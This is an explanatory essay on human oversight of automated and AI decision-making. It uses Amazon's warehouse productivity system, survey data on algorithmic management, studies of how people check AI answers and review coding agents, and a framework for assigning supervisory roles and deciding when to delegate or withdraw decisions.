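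1. The system tracks each worker's productivity and "time off task", the time spent away from handling packages.
2. Managers go round every day asking about absences, such as toilet breaks, and can stop a warning if the answer satisfies them.
3. Otherwise, the system sends the worker a warning.
4. After several warnings, it ends the worker's employment.

According to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*, the letter said the system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". About 300 full-time workers at the Baltimore warehouse, roughly a tenth of the workforce, lost their jobs for inefficiency in just over a year.

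Amazon replied that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed people. It said that the lawyer had made a mistake and that supervisors could intervene. Human Resources Online reports that the company also gave the slowest 5% of workers a training plan and let people appeal.

The two accounts may both be true, since a dismissal can go ahead automatically unless a manager uses their power to stop it. By Baum and Laux's test, that manager is on the loop rather than in it. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system, but it would be more useful to know how often they did.

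The daily conversation is the step most likely to catch a mistake like the one in the invented warehouse case, because a manager asks the worker what happened. But the managers asked about absences, and someone who was ill and working slowly without leaving their station would have had none to explain. In 2021 Amazon began averaging time off task over a longer period (SmarterArticles, 2026, *No Robo Bosses Act*). That helps a worker who has one bad day, but not one who is ill for several weeks.

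The company also said that it changed its targets only when more than 75% of workers at a site were meeting them. If a target rises, a worker whose speed stays the same can go from adequate to failing because colleagues got faster, and no manager has to decide that the worker is now bad at the job.

### How common it is and what it does to workers

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries in mid-2024. These figures come from OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* and Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*:

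| Share of firms that use software to... | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct, monitor or evaluate workers in any way | 90% | 79% |
| Track the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Monitor the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails | 55% | 6% |
| Reward good performance | 83% | 13% |
| Sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% |

In Japan, only 1% of firms used software to sanction poor performance. The definition of a user is broad enough to include a firm whose software only draws up the rota. The 67% for American firms also includes software that partly automates a sanction, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of them let software discipline people by itself.

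Stan reports that the OECD attributes the gap between America and Europe to regulation. In its own summary, the OECD is more cautious and also mentions the attitudes of firms and workers, as well as negotiation between them. Most of these tools don't use AI, so the EU's AI Act may not cover them.

*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites a more recent survey, from October 2026, which found that 42% of small and medium-sized EU companies used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring as one of their uses. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) found that most systems help managers rather than fully automate their decisions, but that they often make work more intense.

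Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* draws on a 2024 survey of working conditions. Employees under algorithmic management generally reported more strain, especially if software monitored their performance or set their schedules. Those who were both monitored and under strain were more likely to report exhaustion and conflict between work and family. These are correlations, and employers may well install monitoring where the work was already hard.

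The harm also seems to depend on the country. Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, linked some forms of digital management to less autonomy and more intense work, but almost only in central and eastern EU countries. In western ones, job quality was generally no worse. They think labour institutions explain the difference. This is plausible, though the two groups of countries differ in other ways. If they are right, a union that can negotiate over a target may protect workers better than a more accurate count of their output would.

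Managers mostly like the tools. In the OECD survey, 60% said their own decisions had improved. Software could also make decisions more consistent, which would help a worker whose supervisor has favourites. But the most common concern, which 28% raised, was that it was unclear who would be accountable for a wrong decision. Nearly as many said they couldn't follow the software's logic, which makes it hard to correct the software or explain its decisions to the worker.

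### AI guardians and who guards them

Suppose AI agents make 10,000 decisions a day. A person who spends two minutes on each can read about 240 in an eight-hour day, so reading all of them would take 42 people. Two minutes may also be too little time to find anything wrong.

Etzioni and Etzioni (2016), in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, proposed that other AI systems, or "AI Guardians", should help supervise AI. They argued that systems that keep learning can drift from their programmers' guidelines, often work in ways people can't understand, and make many choices without human input. One kind of guardian would monitor a self-driving car to make sure it didn't learn to speed from other drivers. Another would audit a hospital system that recommends treatments. A third, the "ethics bot", would infer a person's moral preferences from their past behaviour and use them to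 guide the person's devices.

The ethics bot is the least convincing of these, because people often behave in ways they disapprove of. Someone who has never given to charity may still think they should.

A guardian can fail too. If it needs a second guardian to check it, the second needs a third, and so on. To end this regress, Etzioni and Etzioni propose that people should have the final say over every system and be able to switch it off. This settles who has authority, but people still need to know when to switch a system off, and the guardians were there because people couldn't keep up.

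People can get around part of this problem by testing a guardian on cases with known answers and studying a sample of what it lets through. A guardian may also have an easier job than the system it checks. Etzioni and Etzioni compare it to a circuit breaker, which is much simpler than the wiring it protects. The comparison works well when the danger is easy to measure, such as electric current or a car's speed, but badly for a question like whether a dismissal is fair, because the guardian then has to make the same difficult judgement as the system.

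### How well people judge an AI that knows more than they do

If people make the final check, it matters whether they can tell when an AI is wrong about something they don't know themselves. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with OpenAI models from 2023. The two-choice questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

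In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after a conversation with the AI. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the AI alone scored 75%. For each person, the AI initially answered one of the four questions wrong. People reached the right answer in 72 of those 192 cases (about 38%), but in 20 of the 72, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

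The overall score implies that people also failed to reach the right answer in about 18% of the cases where the AI had been right. Because the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, people had to correct its errors at more than three times that rate to improve on it. They corrected them at only about twice that rate.

Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both answers. This made no clear difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better than the other half when the AI's initial answer was wrong. An organisation that cares most about catching errors might therefore find this approach worth trying.

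Reviewers in the second study had more to work with. The 106 paid freelancers got 48 questions each and about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half also got a checklist written by the AI, but they scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without it. After the research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who finds that three of the AI's claims are true may take this as support for its conclusion.

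Another ten people did the research without seeing the AI's answers, and they also scored 73% on average. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had the AI's help, while two others did very badly. Ten people are too few to show that the AI held anyone back. But two groups with the same average can differ a lot in their value as checkers, because people who mostly agree with the AI will repeat many of its errors, while people who work without it will probably make different ones.

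### How software developers oversee their agents

Software developers have more experience than most people of supervising AI agents. In mid-2025, three Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 developers about how they did it (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*). Twelve of the 17 also worked at Microsoft, so the results may not represent the whole industry.

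Much of the oversight happened before the agent started work. Developers wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and agreed on a plan with it. They split large jobs into small pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, partly because the small pieces were quick to finish. People who give agents longer tasks may watch more often.

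Most of the discussion was about reviewing the finished code. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how it worked. Others found this hard because there was a lot of code and they hadn't written it. Each time they asked for a correction, they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

Many took shortcuts. They checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, or skimmed a summary of the changes. They also treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, which is reasonable if the tests cover everything that matters. But if the agent wrote the tests as well as the code, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

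Developers trusted agents most when they knew the subject least. One released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, saying, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Dhanorkar and colleagues describe such shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. They are probably right, since nobody can study everything a fast agent produces, but an organisation shouldn't count a review like this as an expert check.

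### When two checkers miss the same error

One of the developers gives the same prompt to two different agents and is more confident when they agree. How much their agreement is worth depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If the first checker misses a share m₁ of errors, the chance that an error gets past both is:

m₁ × P(second misses | first missed)

The second term is the chance that the second checker misses an error, given that the first one has already missed it. People often use the second checker's overall miss rate here, which is correct only if the two are independent. Suppose each checker misses 10% of errors:

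| Of the errors the first checker misses, the second also misses... | Errors that get past both | Out of 10,000 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 100 |
| 50% | 5% | 500 |
| 100% (they fail on the same cases) | 10% | 1,000 |

In the last row, the second checker adds nothing, and neither would a third one like it. An extra checker might even do harm by flagging good decisions as wrong.

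The same reasoning applies to agreement. If two agents are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, they are right about 99% of the time when they agree. If they fail on the same questions, they always agree but are right only 90% of the time. The developer can't tell from two matching answers which case applies.

Buying the second checker from another company may reduce the overlap, but giving it different information often matters more. In the warehouse example, the illness isn't in the worker's file. Every AI system that relied on that file would miss it, so the second term is 100% however good the systems are. A supervisor who asks the worker what happened is a much more independent check, even if worse than the software at everything else.

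A person can test whether the checkers miss the same errors without reading every decision. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 decisions are wrong and the checkers raise no false alarms. If the checkers fail independently, about one cleared decision in 900 is wrong. If they fail on the same cases, about one in 90 is. Someone who carefully studies 300 cleared decisions would usually find no errors if the failures are independent, and about three if they are shared. Finding several would mean either that the checkers miss the same errors or that each is worse than its makers believed. This test works only if the person can get information that the checkers didn't have.

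### Dividing the supervisor's job

A human supervisor usually does several jobs at once. When software takes over part of the work, an organisation has to say who does the rest. Somebody has to set the system's aims and thresholds, decide what to delegate to it, halt it, hear appeals and audit the results. The possible holders have different strengths:

| | Developers | Managers | Professionals, such as company doctors | Public bodies | Affected people |
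|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set aims and thresholds | Know what the system can measure, but have no authority over workers | Have the authority, but gain from higher output | Know which exceptions matter | Can set a minimum for every employer | Know what a target costs them |
| Delegate decisions | Have nothing of their own to delegate | Can delegate decisions that are theirs | Can delegate routine parts of their own work | Can forbid or permit it | Can agree to it in their own case |
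| Halt the system | Can stop it at every customer at once | Can act quickly, but lose output | Can recognise some dangers early | Can force a halt, but slowly | Often notice harm first |
| Hear appeals | Can explain an output, but not justify a dismissal | Can do it if they didn't make the decision | Can settle medical or technical questions | Are the most independent, but slow | Can sit on a panel, but not in their own case |
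| Audit | Have access, but want a good result | Have access, but want a good result | Have the skills, but may depend on the client | Can demand records | Can say which errors to look for |

The employer has the authority to set a productivity target, but should have to negotiate it. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that telling workers about a system shortly before installation gives them no real influence, and that collective bargaining should cover its introduction and design. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. The sample is small, but the result is evidence against the common fear that consultation must reduce output.

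Only someone who holds a decision can delegate it. A site manager who may dismiss people shouldn't be able to hand that power to software without the company's agreement, and a supplier shouldn't be able to use an update to extend what its product decides. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* recommends defining oversight separately for each system, even when systems are technically similar. That is good advice, because the same scoring software could award a small bonus in one department and dismiss someone in another.

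Halting a system should be easier than restarting it. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes that an independently governed monitor should stop an AI agent from taking consequential actions outside limits that people have authorised in advance. An accountable person would then have to approve the restart. Nobody has built or tested this design. It also assumes that stopping is safe, which is true of a system that decides on dismissals but may not be true of one that decides which patients a hospital sees first. A hospital needs a rota of staff who can take over when the system stops.

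Workers often see the harm from a system first but have the least power to stop it. Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to have a legal duty to suspend harmful systems, and think employers should remain responsible even when a supplier provides the software. This duty would be stronger if a workers' representative could trigger a temporary halt, although an employer would reasonably want a quick ruling on whether the representative's complaint was sound.

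The person who hears an appeal should be able to look for new facts. A second AI system that rereads the same file is a poor appeal body for the same reason it is a poor checker. The auditor should be independent of whoever set the thresholds, because someone who set a threshold is unlikely to report that it was the problem. Small firms can't give every role to a different person, but they can keep the auditor separate and send appeals to someone who had no part in the original decision.

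### When to delegate a decision and when to take it back

Whether to delegate a particular decision depends on four things:

- **Stakes:** how much harm a wrong decision does, including any later decisions that depend on it.
- **Reversibility:** whether someone can undo the decision fully, and soon enough.
- **Detectability:** whether anyone would find out that the decision was wrong.
- **Evaluative content:** how far the decision depends on what matters, as well as on what happened.

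An organisation shouldn't just add these criteria up. High stakes needn't rule out a machine if mistakes show quickly, as they do with insulin doses. A low-stakes decision can be a worse candidate if nobody would notice the mistakes, because they could continue for years. The other criteria also depend on detecting mistakes, since an organisation can't reverse a mistake it doesn't know about.

In the warehouse, the criteria give different answers for different steps:

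| Step | Stakes | Reversible? | Would an error come to light? | Value judgement? | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count items per hour | Low | Yes | Yes, from the scanner records | Very little | Software |
| Notice a sudden drop and alert a supervisor | Low if others also watch for drops | Yes | A false alarm would, but a missed drop might not | Very little | Software, with spot checks |
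| Issue a warning | High if warnings lead to dismissal | Yes, if someone withdraws it in time | Only if the worker objects | Some | Supervisor, after talking to the worker |
| Dismiss the worker | High | Only partly | Rarely | Yes | Manager, after hearing the worker |
| Block a dismissal letter if the file has no record of that conversation | Low | Yes | Yes | None | Software |

If three warnings lead to dismissal, a company that automates warnings has also delegated most of the dismissal decision, even if a manager signs the final letter. This is easy to miss because a single warning does little harm and so seems suitable for automation. California's SB 947 covers discipline as well as dismissal, which makes the problem harder for employers there to overlook.

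In the last row, the software supervises the manager. It can keep a busy manager from forgetting the conversation, but it can't measure whether the conversation was any good.

Before the company delegates a decision to an AI, it should decide what would make it take that decision back, because afterwards there will always be a reason to wait for more data. Suppose it automates first warnings anyway, because its supervisors are short of time. Every three months, someone from outside the warehouse could investigate 300 randomly chosen warnings and talk to the workers who got them. If three or more of those workers had a good reason for their low output, the automatic warnings would stop.

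This rule would stop the system in about 94% of audits if 2% of all warnings were unjustified, and in about 2% of audits if only 0.2% were. The company might want a stricter rule or a larger sample, and should negotiate both with the workers, since the errors that an audit misses harm them.

Some events should suspend the delegation without waiting for an audit, such as a new version of the software, a change in the target, or the discovery of a single error that could affect many people. If the system turns out to have no sickness records, for example, every worker who has been ill since the company installed it may have had an unjustified warning. Switching the system off would protect only the workers who fall ill later. Someone would also have to find the earlier warnings, withdraw them and reopen any dismissals they led to.
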